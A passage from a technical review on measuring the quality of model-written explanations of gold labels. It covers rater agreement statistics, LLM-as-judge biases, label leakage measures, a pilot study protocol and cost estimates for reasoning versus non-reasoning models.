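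Suppose three raters give an explanation 5, 5 and 4. The mean is 4.67, and the squared distances from it add up to 0.67. Dividing by the number of raters minus one gives S² = 0.33, so r*wg = 1 − 0.33/4 = 0.92.

A high value on this index does not show that raters can tell good explanations from bad ones. Suppose the three raters never read the explanations, and each tosses a coin to choose between 4 and 5. A quarter of the time all three scores match and the index is 1. The rest of the time one score differs from the other two and the index is 0.92. The average is about 0.94, which is as high as the agreement Hasanain and colleagues report for some of their English ratings. Their raters probably did read the explanations, but we can't confirm that from the index.

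*An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners* (O'Neill, 2017) describes two other properties of r*wg. It equals 0.5, not 0, when raters choose at random among all five scores, and it may rise as the average rating approaches either end of the scale. For example, if three raters' scores average 4.72 across a dataset, the average r*wg can't fall below 0.72, however much they disagree, because an average that high allows very few low scores.

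Common rules of thumb can therefore mislead. *The Relationship between Psychological Safety and Management Team Effectiveness* lists 0.71 to 0.90 as "strong agreement", but that range is for an older version of the index, which compares the ratings with random answers and scores random answers as 0.

A better check is the intraclass correlation, which measures whether scores vary more between explanations than between raters of the same explanation. In *Developing measures to assess constructs from the Inner Setting domain*, a study of health clinics, agreement within clinics looked good on all seven scales (0.73 to 0.91 on the older index), yet the intraclass correlation was negative on one of them. On that scale, people in the same clinic differed more than the clinics did, so its scores could not distinguish between the clinics.

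Kappa corrects agreement for chance, but it can be low even when raters mostly agree, if almost every explanation gets the same score. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) warns of this in its own ratings, most of which were the top score. A simple precaution is to mix deliberately bad explanations in with the real ones and see whether the raters mark them down.

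### Choosing between two explanations

In a blind pairwise comparison, a rater sees an item, its label and two explanations in random order, without the models' names. The rater picks the better explanation or calls a tie. A strict rater and a generous one can make the same choice even if they would give different scores, and the comparison can reveal a difference between two explanations that would have received the same score.

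However, head-to-head choices show only which explanations raters prefer. For example, raters preferred GPT-3's explanations to the poor ones in CoS-E, but this did not show that GPT-3's were good. Also collecting a small set of ordinary ratings would show whether the preferred explanations are good.

If two models are equally good, each should win about half the pairs. The number of pairs needed to detect a true preference *p* depends on how far *p* is from one half. For an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level, the formula is:

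n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

For a true preference of 60%, the top line is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 194 pairs.

| True preference for one model | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 194 |
| 70% | about 47 |

With 50 pairs, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/50), or about 14 percentage points. If one model wins 30 of the 50, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. A pilot this small would probably detect a 70% preference, but it would miss a 60% preference about three times in four.

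The calculation counts pairs of explanations, so three raters who judge the same 50 pairs contribute 50 to the total, even though they produce 150 votes. Ties reduce the effective number. If a fifth of pairs end in a tie, the team needs about 243 pairs to get 194 decisions. A team that wants separate conclusions for Arabic and English needs the full number in each language.

### Similarity to a reference text

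Automatic scores avoid the cost of recruiting people. One such score, BERTScore, compares an explanation with a reference explanation. It uses a language model to represent each word as a list of numbers that depends on the word's context. It then matches every word in each text with the most similar word in the other and combines the similarities into one score, so an explanation can score well without using the same words as the reference.

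Hasanain and colleagues used BERTScore to compare their student model's explanations with o1's. Training raised the score from 0.596 to 0.751 in English and from 0.507 to 0.706 in Arabic, which shows that the student learned to write more like o1. The same comparison would be a poor way to choose between o1 and GPT-4o, because o1 would match its own text perfectly and GPT-4o would lose points for giving a good reason that o1 hadn't mentioned.

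References written by people would remove that advantage, but people can explain the same label in different ways. Explanations with similar wording can also have very different meanings. "The writer wants the lane built" and "The writer does not want the lane built" share most of their words but support opposite labels.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, gives some evidence that wording and logic are separate. The researchers scored the judges' explanations of their verdicts with chrF++, which measures overlapping characters and words, and also measured how often each judge's explanations implied its own verdict. Across the judges, the two measures had a rank correlation of only 0.24, where 1 would mean that both ranked the judges in the same order.

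### Scorers trained on human judgments

A trained scorer is a model that predicts how people would judge an explanation, so it needs no reference text. One such scorer, Acceptability, was trained on the accept-or-reject votes that Wiegreffe and colleagues collected on GPT-3's explanations of sentence pairs.

In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) tested Acceptability on 1,560 explanations from 13 models. The models were versions of two fairly small language models, T5-Large and OLMo-7B, that the team had trained on different sets of explanations. The test covered sentence pairs, fact-checking and errors in news summaries. For each model, the team took 15 correctly labelled items per class.

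Three crowdworkers judged whether each explanation justified the gold label. "Yes" counted as 1, "weakly yes" as 2/3, "weakly no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0. The team compared each explanation's average human score with four automatic scores. Acceptability had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.484, followed by Themis, a scorer built on Llama 3, at 0.387. The correlation was 0.219 for TigerScore (ignoring the sign, because lower TigerScores are better) and 0.123 for Auto-J.

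A correlation of 0.484 is high enough to find broad differences between models, but too low to choose between models of similar quality. Two of the 13 models had the same human average of 0.631, yet their Acceptability scores were 0.317 and 0.423. The scorer did clearly identify the worst model, which people also placed last by a wide margin.

A scorer may also give higher scores to text that resembles its training data. Acceptability was trained on the same collection of sentence pairs that e-SNLI explains, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this may have raised the scores of the models they trained on e-SNLI. They also worried that using a smaller version of the scorer to select training examples might have inflated the results. When they selected examples with Themis instead, the resulting model's Acceptability score barely changed (0.303 compared with 0.307), so that worry seems unfounded.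 The study doesn't show whether Acceptability could rank the explanations of two much stronger models, or work for Arabic propaganda.

### Language models as judges

A general language model can also rate explanations or choose between them, and its main appeal is that it costs less than human raters. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) estimates that having three people check one explanation costs about $0.60, compared with about $0.017 for GPT-6 Astra.

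In that study, the judge was stricter than the human raters. It accepted 247 explanations, and most raters agreed with it on 238 of them. In 33 of the 42 disagreements, it rejected an explanation that most raters had accepted. A team could therefore use it to find explanations that are probably sound, though it would also reject some good ones.

Other judges are more lenient. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), 12 people and three judge models assessed 24 explanations of software failures. The people and the models mostly agreed about whether an explanation gave the cause of a failure and something useful to do about it. They agreed less about brevity, where the models passed about 90% of the explanations, more than the people did. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found at best fair agreement between judge models and a legal expert, and that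 result is uncertain because the sample contained only 30 documents.

Two judges can also disagree. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini use explanations to predict a model's answers. Their predictions matched exactly for 53% of the step-by-step explanations, but for only 14% of one type of explanation that a language model had rewritten. Exact matching is a strict test for free text, but these results are a good reason to compare a judge with people on the same task.

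### Do judges favour their own family?

When a judge compares two explainers, it may favour text from its own model family, meaning models from the same developer and series. This bias is hard to measure because, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) notes, a judge that gives its own answers higher scores may have written better ones.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) separated bias from quality by having models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge answers from all four, producing 9,312 judgments on 194 prompts. How much more a judge supports its own family than the others partly reflects the quality of the answers. By that measure, Qwen looked heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi hardly biased at all, but much of the difference arose because Qwen had written the strongest answers and Yi the weakest.

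The team therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Counting ties as half a win, Qwen's answers won 62.0% of comparisons when Qwen was the judge and 54.4% when the other families were. This is a bias of 7.6 points, and Yi's was the same. All four families favoured their own answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%.

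The order of the answers was an even bigger problem. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judge changed its choice of winner in 55.4% of cases. A judge should therefore see every pair in both orders, and a win should count only if the judge picks the same answer both times.

Those judges were all older open models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet as judges and used tasks where software could check each verdict. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as to pass failing code from unrelated models. Such mistakes were rare, since 97% of its verdicts were correct.

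On an instruction-following benchmark, Pombal and colleagues found more bias when judges chose between two answers than when they rated one at a time. More reasoning effort did not reduce the bias on that benchmark. A panel of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

Some judges favour their own text and others are harder on it, so researchers can't correct for the bias by subtracting a standard amount. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own families, by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family than the other judges were. In *UDA* (2025), the bias ranged from −38% to +90% across models on one benchmark.

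These studies used chat answers, code and story feedback, so the size of the bias may differ for explanations of gold labels. A judge from a third model family is still the safer choice, but it won't remove every bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes that judges also tend to favour longer text, so a reasoning model could win simply by writing more.

### Label leakage

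An explanation can impress a rater or a judge by stating the label confidently, without evidence. This label leakage is hard to measure because a good explanation also makes the label easy to guess.

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use "leaking" more broadly, for any explanation from which a reader can work out the label without seeing the item. They estimate that human explanations leak in this sense about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI, but they do not consider this a fault in itself.

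Their measure, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), is based on how much an explanation helps someone who already has the item. A small language model called the simulator predicts the label from the item alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If it succeeds with the explanation alone, that explanation goes into the leaking group. Within each group, the gain is the simulator's accuracy with both texts minus its accuracy with the item alone. LAS is the average of the two gains:

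LAS = ½ × (gain in the leaking group + gain in the non-leaking group)

For example, suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. For those 80, the simulator gets 60 labels right from the items alone and 76 with the explanations added, a gain of 16/80 = 0.20. For the other 20, it goes from 12 right to 13, a gain of 0.05. LAS is the average of the two gains, 0.125. Without the grouping, the gain would be 17/100 = 0.17, and nearly all of it would come from leaking explanations.

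Giving the groups equal weight stops the larger one from dominating. But within the leaking group, an explanation that restates the label can produce as much gain as one that cites evidence. LAS also leaves little room for improvement if the simulator can already label most items correctly without help. Hase and colleagues designed LAS to test faithfulness, meaning how well explanations help the simulator predict a model's own output. With gold labels, it measures only how much an explanation helps the simulator find the label.

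REV, published by Hanjie Chen and colleagues in 2023, is one of two later measures that try to isolate what an explanation adds. It uses an empty explanation that joins the item and the label in a sentence, such as "The comment about twelve cyclists is against the lane". One model predicts the label from that sentence alone, and another also gets the real explanation. REV measures how much the real explanation raises the log probability of the label. An explanation that only restates the item and label should add almost nothing, but one with real evidence can also score low if the empty sentence already makes the label nearly certain.

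RORA, introduced by Zhengping Jiang and colleagues in 2024, deals more directly with wording that gives the label away. It identifies words that seem to reveal the label and creates copies of the explanation in which those words differ. It then trains a model to predict the label consistently across the copies, so that the model relies less on those words. An explanation scores well if the rest of it still helps to predict the label.

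Explanations can still reveal the label after the label words are deleted. In *READER*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide whether a person or an AI wrote a text and to explain its decision before giving a verdict. They then removed the words "AI" and "human" from the explanations and trained a simple classifier on the remaining text, which recovered the model's verdict 99.8% of the time.

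Su and colleagues conclude that the explanations contain information supporting the verdict beyond the label words. That information could be evidence or a habit of phrasing. If the model calls a text "generic" or "polished" whenever it is about to answer "AI", those words reveal the verdict just as well as the label would. The classifier isn't given the original text, so it can't detect whether the description is true.

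One of READER's explanations shows why this matters. READER correctly judged that an AI had written a short review of cat food. One reason it gave was a slight inconsistency between "praising taste" and "emphasizing convenience", but the review mentions neither taste nor convenience.

The classifier also recovered 97.8% of the wrong verdicts. *PRIMEAPE* found a similar but weaker pattern, in which 65.8% of the explanations for judges' wrong verdicts still implied those verdicts. The classifier also worked poorly in some languages. On human explanations, it found the right label 81% to 88% of the time in six languages, but only 56% in Yoruba.

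Someone has to compare the explanation with the item to separate evidence from leakage. The words or claims the explanation cites should appear in the item and bear on the label. It also helps to pair the explanation with a different item that has the same label. If it fits that item equally well, it probably contains little information about the original.

### A comparison spoiled by formatting

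Even a blind comparison can go wrong if the explanations are presented badly. In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), 17 experts reviewed 11 models' answers to questions about life-cycle assessment, which estimates a product's environmental impact from raw materials to disposal. The experts rated the quality of each answer's explanation from 1 to 4 without knowing which model had written it.

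DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored lowest for explanation, at 2.125, while the other ten models scored between 2.5 and 3.17. The survey displayed DeepSeek-R1's reasoning trace and answer as one continuous text, which confused reviewers when the trace stopped abruptly and the answer began. Donaldson and colleagues think this probably caused the low score.

DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored 2.25 on scientific accuracy, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.688 on explanations. So the survey is not good evidence that DeepSeek-R1 explains things badly. Very few answers had more than one reviewer, so the team could not measure how well the experts agreed.

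### A protocol for a pilot study

The following protocol is for a team choosing between a reasoning model and a weaker model, which here means one that does not reason before answering.

1. Decide in advance what result would justify the more expensive model. For example, the team might require it to win at least 60% of the decided pairs, with a confidence interval that excludes 50%.

2. Draw about 250 items at random for each language or task that needs its own conclusion. This allows for some ties. Make sure that every label is well represented. Set aside another 30 items for developing the prompt.

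3. Give both models the same item, gold label, definitions and annotators' marks. Spend the same number of attempts refining the prompt for each, using only the 30 development items. If the best prompts differ, run both models with both prompts.

4. Set the same length limit for both and record the actual lengths. Don't cut long explanations short, since an unfinished sentence is easy to spot. Ask the model for a shorter version instead, and apply the same rule to both models. At the end, check whether the winner still wins among pairs of similar length.

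5. Fix the reasoning effort and record it with the exact model version and date. Allow enough output tokens for the trace as well as the explanation. If the provider lets users turn reasoning off, add that setting as a third condition. Two different models differ in much more than whether they reason, so this is the cleanest way to find out whether the reasoning itself helps.

6. Show raters only the final explanations, in identical formatting. Remove traces, headings and opening phrases such as "Certainly". Keep a record of any refusal or objection to the label.

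7. Have three people judge each pair independently, in random order and without model names. Let them choose a tie, and let them flag a label they think is wrong. Include about 20 control pairs in which one explanation belongs to a different item with the same label. Raters who often prefer the misplaced explanation are not reading closely enough. Afterwards, ask the raters to guess which model wrote what. If they guess well, the blinding has failed.

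8. Have someone check a sample of both models' explanations against the items for invented details and restated labels. Ratings from 1 to 5 on the same sample will show whether the winning explanations are good or merely better.

9. Take the majority choice for each pair and report the wins, losses, ties and confidence interval, with separate results for each label. Leave out the control pairs. If a language model will judge further pairs, choose one from a third family, show it each pair in both orders, and first compare its choices with the human ones.

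Having three raters each judge 250 pairs would cost about $300, at $12 an hour and two minutes per judgment. If the interval still includes 50% at the end of the pilot, the result is inconclusive and does not show that the models are equally good.

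## On which tasks do reasoning models write better explanations than weaker models?

No published comparison seems to meet all the conditions of that protocol, so there is no reliable list of tasks yet. In the closest one, Dhaini and colleagues had a reasoning model and a weaker model explain the same gold labels on six tasks. The reasoning model's explanations were slightly more useful for detecting sarcasm and less useful for natural language inference, the sentence-pair task in e-SNLI. On the other four tasks, the two models' explanations differed little in usefulness.

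### Two explainers, six tasks

The reasoning model was OpenAI's o3-mini. The weaker model was GPT-4o-mini, which answers without a reasoning trace. Both are small and much less capable than current models. For most tasks, the prompt contained the item, its gold label, and an instruction to write a concise explanation.

Dhaini and colleagues then put the explanations into prompts for four models: GPT-4o-mini itself, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and a Mistral model (7 billion). Each prompt contained six items with explanations and gold labels, followed by a new item to answer. As in their test of self-explanations, the team used examples that the model had previously got wrong, here picked at random, and measured usefulness by accuracy on new items. The table shows the four models' average accuracy over five runs.

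| Task | Examples without explanations | With GPT-4o-mini's explanations | With o3-mini's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.587 | 0.801 | 0.814 |
| Boolean logic | 0.671 | 0.900 | 0.916 |
| Causal judgment | 0.619 | 0.650 | 0.654 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.724 | 0.768 | 0.765 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.791 | 0.799 | 0.780 |
| Natural language inference | 0.724 | 0.701 | 0.608 |

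Most gaps between the explainers are tiny. The datasets have only 168 to 310 questions, so the lead of 0.013 on sarcasm amounts to about two questions, and the lead on causal judgment amounts to less than one.

The team also tried four other ways of choosing the six examples, which gives a rough check on these results. o3-mini's explanations did better on sarcasm every time, by less than 0.03, and GPT-4o-mini's did better on natural language inference every time. On Boolean logic, mathematics and commonsense questions, which model's explanations did better depended on how the examples were chosen. These aren't independent tests, because they all use the same explanations.

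GPT-4o-mini was both an explainer and one of the four models being tested. It was more accurate with o3-mini's explanations than with its own on five of the six tasks, and only 0.001 less accurate on the other. The 8-billion-parameter Llama and the Mistral model, however, each did better with GPT-4o-mini's explanations than with o3-mini's on five tasks. The best explainer may therefore depend on which model will use the explanations, although many of these differences are small.

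### The poor result on natural language inference

On natural language inference, the four models did worse with o3-mini's explanations than with no explanations. Most of the drop came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which scored 0.722 with GPT-4o-mini's explanations and 0.435 with o3-mini's. Its score with o3-mini's also varied a lot from run to run (standard deviation 0.130). Without this model, the average gap between the explainers shrinks from 0.093 to 0.028. The gap was also much smaller, between 0.016 and 0.033, when examples were chosen in other ways.

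The prompt may be partly responsible. For this task alone, Dhaini and colleagues asked for exactly one sentence connecting the premise to the hypothesis without hinting at the label. This guards against label leakage but makes it hard to argue for the label.

In one example, the premise was "A man dressed for cooler weather blows leaves", the hypothesis was the garbled "A man for cooler weather", and the gold label was "neutral". GPT-4o-mini wrote that the man is dressed appropriately for the weather. o3-mini wrote that the premise describes the man's preparedness in more detail than the hypothesis. Neither explanation justifies "neutral", and both fit "entailment" better. The human explanation in the dataset, that the two descriptions mean the same thing, has the same problem, so the label itself may be wrong.

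Reasoning models may also read sentences more literally than annotators do. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) links thinking before answering to literal readings of "some" and "or". In everyday speech, "some of the guests left" suggests that others stayed, but it is literally true even if everyone left. A model that reads the sentence literally could struggle to justify a label based on the everyday meaning. This is only a guess about o3-mini, because nobody seems to have tested it on explanations of gold labels.

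### Usefulness in a prompt is not quality for a reader

An explanation can help a model answer other questions even if it doesn't explain its own item well. In one causal judgment item, a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. Professor Smith and an assistant each take one, and later the receptionist needs to write down a message but has no pens left. The question is whether Professor Smith caused the problem, and the gold label is yes.

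o3-mini explained that taking a pen reduced the supply, which is equally true of the assistant. GPT-4o-mini added that the professor's action was unauthorised, which is what distinguishes him from the assistant. Many readers would probably prefer GPT-4o-mini's explanation here, even though o3-mini's explanations gave slightly higher accuracy on this task overall.

Dhaini and colleagues also tested prompts that paired explanations with the wrong items. On sarcasm, this lowered accuracy by only 0.033 for GPT-4o-mini's explanations and 0.061 for o3-mini's. Accuracy was still about 0.76, compared with 0.614 for the same examples without explanations, so most of the benefit did not depend on having the right explanation.

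The prompt template may account for much of that benefit, because it had the models write their own explanation before answering. Ordinary step-by-step prompting without examples scored 0.752 on sarcasm. The content of the explanations mattered more on natural language inference, where mismatched explanations lowered accuracy by 0.162 and 0.128.

### Harder items

In *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?*, Saha, Hase and colleagues (2022) found that an example's difficulty mattered a great deal for GPT-3's explanations, even when GPT-3 was given the correct answer. They used sentences with a blank and two possible fillers, and measured difficulty by how confident another model was in the correct filler during training. People and GPT-3 explained the gold answers as general rules, such as "If X is larger than Y, then X does not fit in Y."

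GPT-3's rules were as grammatical as the human ones at every level of difficulty. On easy items they also supported the answer almost as well, though the human rules applied more widely. On hard items, GPT-3's rules supported the answer less well than the human ones in more than 46% of cases. For a sentence about choosing between a T-shirt and a sweater on a hot day, the human rule was that people choose the cooler of two garments in hot weather, while GPT-3 wrote, "If X is hot, then Y should be worn." GPT-3 had the correct answer, the T-shirt, but its rule doesn't explain why that answer is correct.

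People also struggled with the hard items, and only about two-thirds of their rules for those items were general enough. Current models are far better than GPT-3, so the result is mainly a reason to report easy and hard items separately. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a reasoning model and a weaker one.

Evidence from question answering suggests that reasoning might help more on mathematical and algorithmic tasks than on vision tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested current models at different effort levels. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from high to low lowered its score by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but only 3.1 on vision tasks. Across models, more effort mainly improved consistency. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 35.3% of question families correctly on all four attempts at low effort and 67.6% at high effort, but at both levels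 it nearly always succeeded at least once.

An explainer that has the gold label doesn't need to find the answer, so reasoning models' gains in accuracy may not carry over to explanations. They are most likely to carry over where an explanation needs several correct steps, as in mathematics or logic. Even there, o3-mini had no clear advantage over GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because the problems were easy enough for both. On simple questions, *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found no significant correlation between how much longer models thought and how much their accuracy improved.

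Reasoning can also introduce mistakes. Shi and colleagues examined stance and reading-comprehension items that a 7-billion-parameter model got right when it answered directly but wrong when it reasoned first. Most of the errors came from misunderstanding part of the text, not from faulty logic. The model tended to analyse the whole passage when a few key words would have been enough, giving it more chances to misread something. The problem was smaller in larger models. Without extra training, reasoning first slightly lowered average accuracy for the smallest model and raised it by 1.84 points for a 32-billion-parameter one.

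### Is it the reasoning that helps?

Even a well-run version of the PropXplain pilot could not show that reasoning itself improves explanations, because o1 and GPT-4o may also differ in size, training data and writing style. These other differences matter to a team deciding whether to pay for reasoning in general, but not to one choosing only between these two models.

Whether readers prefer a reasoning model's short stories can depend on which models are compared. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared 60 pairs of stories without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o in 60.0% of choices when GPT-5 set its own reasoning effort and in 62.9% when its effort was high. But they preferred DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, in 42.9% of choices, and that result could be due to chance.

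The researchers warn that such pairs are not "clean ablations of reasoning", because reasoning is not the only thing that differs within a pair. Their automated judge's scores did not show the disagreement between model families, because the reasoning model got the higher overall score in 59 of the 60 pairs.

Turning reasoning on and off within one model is a cleaner test, and *DatalogBench* (2026) did this with DeepSeek V4 Flash. However, the lowest setting doesn't always turn reasoning off completely; *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that a Gemini 3 Flash preview still used a little. No 2026 study seems to have had people blindly compare one model's explanations of gold labels at different effort levels.

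*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) came closest, although it studied self-explanations and used no human raters. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 invented profiles of bank clients and had it choose one of 13 financial advisors for each client and name the three facts about the client that had most influenced its choice. To test a fact, they hid the other 17 and counted how often GPT-5.4 still chose the same advisor. If it did so more often with a fact it hadn't named than with one it had, they counted this as an omission.

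GPT-5.4 made such an omission in 76% of its explanations without reasoning, and in 60%, 48% and 40% at low, medium and high effort. When it rated the risk of prompts instead, omissions fell from 25% without reasoning to 3% at high effort. More effort didn't steadily improve its ranking of the three facts. On the advisor task, the correlation between its ranking and the effect of changing each fact rose from 0.194 without reasoning to 0.452 at medium effort, then fell to 0.353 at high effort.

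This is good evidence that reasoning can help a model identify what its own choices depend on. It doesn't show that reasoning helps a model justify someone else's label, and it doesn't measure whether readers find the explanations convincing. At higher effort, GPT-5.4 may also have made different choices that were easier to summarise in three facts.

Comparisons like this can go wrong if the model runs out of tokens. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) reports that turning on thinking in two Qwen3.5 models led to the loss of up to 99% of outputs to cut-offs and repetitive loops. The surviving outputs were for easier items, so a simple comparison would have overstated how well the thinking mode performed.

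Reasoning may also make explanations tidier. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found that models with thinking turned off were more likely to include their working in the visible answer, along with self-corrections and repeated fragments. A reasoning model can do this work in its trace, which helps when the explanation has to be short. o3-mini's explanations were shorter than GPT-4o-mini's on five of the six tasks. On Boolean logic, they averaged 34 words against 44. But Dhaini and colleagues found no clear link between an explanation's length and its usefulness.

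### Subjective labels, other languages and specialist fields

The PropXplain pilot seems to be the only published comparison of a reasoning model and a weaker model at explaining subjective labels such as propaganda or hate speech, and it reports no numbers. *HateXScore* (2026) compares how seven models, including GPT-4o and three sizes of Gemma, explain hate-speech decisions, but none of them is a reasoning model.

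*PerSo* (2026) tested how well models understand people in persuasive conversations, which is indirect evidence about explanations. Turning on thinking raised the largest Qwen-3.5 model's accuracy from 41.0% to 48.75% on one kind of question. On questions about people's beliefs, which the text usually makes explicit, its accuracy fell slightly, from 80.5% to 79.0%. On questions about intent, a medium-sized version's accuracy fell from 73.75% to 66.5%. *PerSo* concludes that thinking helps most when the text is ambiguous. If the same is true of explanations, thinking might help more with explaining sarcasm or veiled insults than open abuse.

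Language can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators rated explanations of hate speech from two model configurations. They found the two similar in quality, but rated the Greek explanations slightly less fluent than those in the other languages. Models can also miss what makes a phrase offensive. In a Hindi comment shown in *X-MuTeST* (2026), a human annotator marked the word for "dogs" and phrases meaning "to feel offended" and "to bark", while the language models marked only the word for "dogs".

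More reasoning may not help if the model lacks the cultural knowledge. Marking words in the prompt would at least show it which words matter. *MFTCXplain* (2025) reports that in some languages, models added unrequested material even when told to be brief. No published study seems to have run a blind comparison that varies only the reasoning setting in a language with little training data.

Expert explanations from specialist fields could be used for such a test. *CGBench* (2025) includes 2,680 explanations of scientific evidence written by experts in clinical genetics. A language model judges whether another model's explanation refers to the same evidence as the expert's and draws the same conclusion, so a valid explanation based on other evidence would score badly. Medical or legal researchers may have compared how well reasoning and weaker models explain gold labels, but no such study is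 widely cited in work on these datasets.

### A smaller model can also be trained to explain

A weaker model's size is a poor predictor of how well it explains. Shi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on explanations they had collected from Hunyuan-turbo, leaving out the task they would test it on. They did this for four tasks and had annotators compare 50 explanations per model on each. The small model's explanations were about as good as Hunyuan-turbo's and better than those of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that hadn't been trained on the collected explanations.

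The small model had been trained on Hunyuan-turbo's explanations of other tasks, which were in the style the annotators were asked to value, while the large model had not. Each model also explained its own predicted label.

Better explanations didn't always come with better labels. The trained 7-billion-parameter model was slightly more accurate than the 72-billion-parameter one on reading comprehension (81.4 against 80.0) and stance (89.4 against 89.2). It was much less accurate on Chinese linguistics (53.2 against 58.2) and on reading comprehension that requires common sense (73.1 against 84.6). Lower accuracy matters less when the prompt already contains the gold label, but the explanation may still need knowledge the model lacks.

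Compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware can also weaken it. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) stored models' parameters less precisely and then collected their self-explanations. Quality fell by up to 4.4% on automatic measures, and ratings of coherence and trustworthiness from 48 people fell by up to 8.5%. Larger compressed models did not always explain better than smaller uncompressed ones. Even without compression, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's explanations were less similar to human ones than those of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, though similarity is only a rough guide to quality.

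### What the reasoning costs

Providers normally charge for the trace at the output rate, so the cost for *N* items is:

cost = N × (input tokens × input price + (trace tokens + output tokens) × output price)

Suppose each explanation is 80 tokens long and the reasoning model first writes a 600-token trace. It generates 680 tokens per item instead of 80, so at the same price per token its output costs 8.5 times as much. In general, the multiple is 1 + trace tokens / explanation tokens, so for a given trace length it is largest when the explanations are short.

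The total bill rises less than that because the input is the same for both models. The table gives totals for 27,000 items, roughly the size of PropXplain, with 400 input tokens per item. It uses invented prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens.

| Trace tokens per item | Output cost compared with no trace | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × | $21.60 |
| 100 | 2.25 × | $35.10 |
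| 600 | 8.5 × | $102.60 |
| 2,000 | 26 × | $291.60 |

If the reasoning model also costs five times as much per token, the total for a 600-token trace becomes $513. A team should replace these figures with the provider's current prices and the average trace length from its own trial, since trace lengths vary widely between models, effort levels and items. Dhaini and colleagues don't report an effort level or trace lengths for o3-mini, so we can't tell from their results how much extra the reasoning cost per item.

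At the invented prices, generating a 600-token trace for each of 27,000 items adds $81, which is less than the $300 or so that human raters would cost in the pilot study described earlier. For two million items, the traces add $6,000, and a pilot could easily save more than it costs.

Reasoning also takes time. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on assigning standard codes to German tumour diagnoses. Thinking mode took 7.9 to 37 seconds per question, over 100 times as long as answering directly, and accuracy often fell. The ratio would be smaller for explanations, because even a model that doesn't reason has to write more than a code. But at 10 seconds each, 27,000 explanations would take about three days if the model wrote them one at a time, so a team would probably run many requests at once.

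## Do the explanations improve classifiers trained on them?

Adding explanations to the training data produces a classifier that can explain its labels, but it often doesn't make those labels more accurate, and sometimes makes them slightly less accurate. The accuracy gains researchers have found depended heavily on how they trained the classifier.

Hasanain and colleagues directly tested whether explanations improve a classifier by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on PropXplain twice, once on labels alone and once on labels followed by o1's explanations. The table also includes two older and much smaller models that only predict labels, AraBERT for Arabic and BERT-base for English. Accuracy here is the paper's micro-F1, which equals accuracy when every item gets exactly one label.

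| Student | Arabic accuracy | Arabic macro-F1 | English accuracy | English macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, labels only | 0.794 | 0.780 | 0.766 | 0.686 |
| Llama 3.1, labels and explanations | 0.775 | 0.760 | 0.781 | 0.675 |
| AraBERT or BERT-base, labels only | 0.762 | 0.749 | 0.772 | 0.691 |

Training with explanations gave the team readable output but did not improve the labels. Macro-F1 was 0.020 lower in Arabic and 0.011 lower in English. These differences are small. The drop in Arabic accuracy amounts to about 25 of the 1,326 test items, and the team reports only one score per model, so another training run might have given a different result.

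In English, accuracy rose even though macro-F1 fell. The scores and label counts imply that the label-only model found about 120 of the 257 propagandistic test sentences and raised about 80 false alarms, while the model trained with explanations found about 97 and raised about 42. It labelled fewer sentences as propagandistic, which might suit a moderator who wants fewer false alarms but not a researcher who wants to find as much propaganda as possible.

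### How a long explanation can drown out the label

Shi and colleagues offer a plausible reason for such drops in performance. A language model learns by predicting each next token in a training text, and a token's loss is high when the model gave that token a low probability. Training software normally averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch. An explanation has many more tokens than a label, so it dominates the average.

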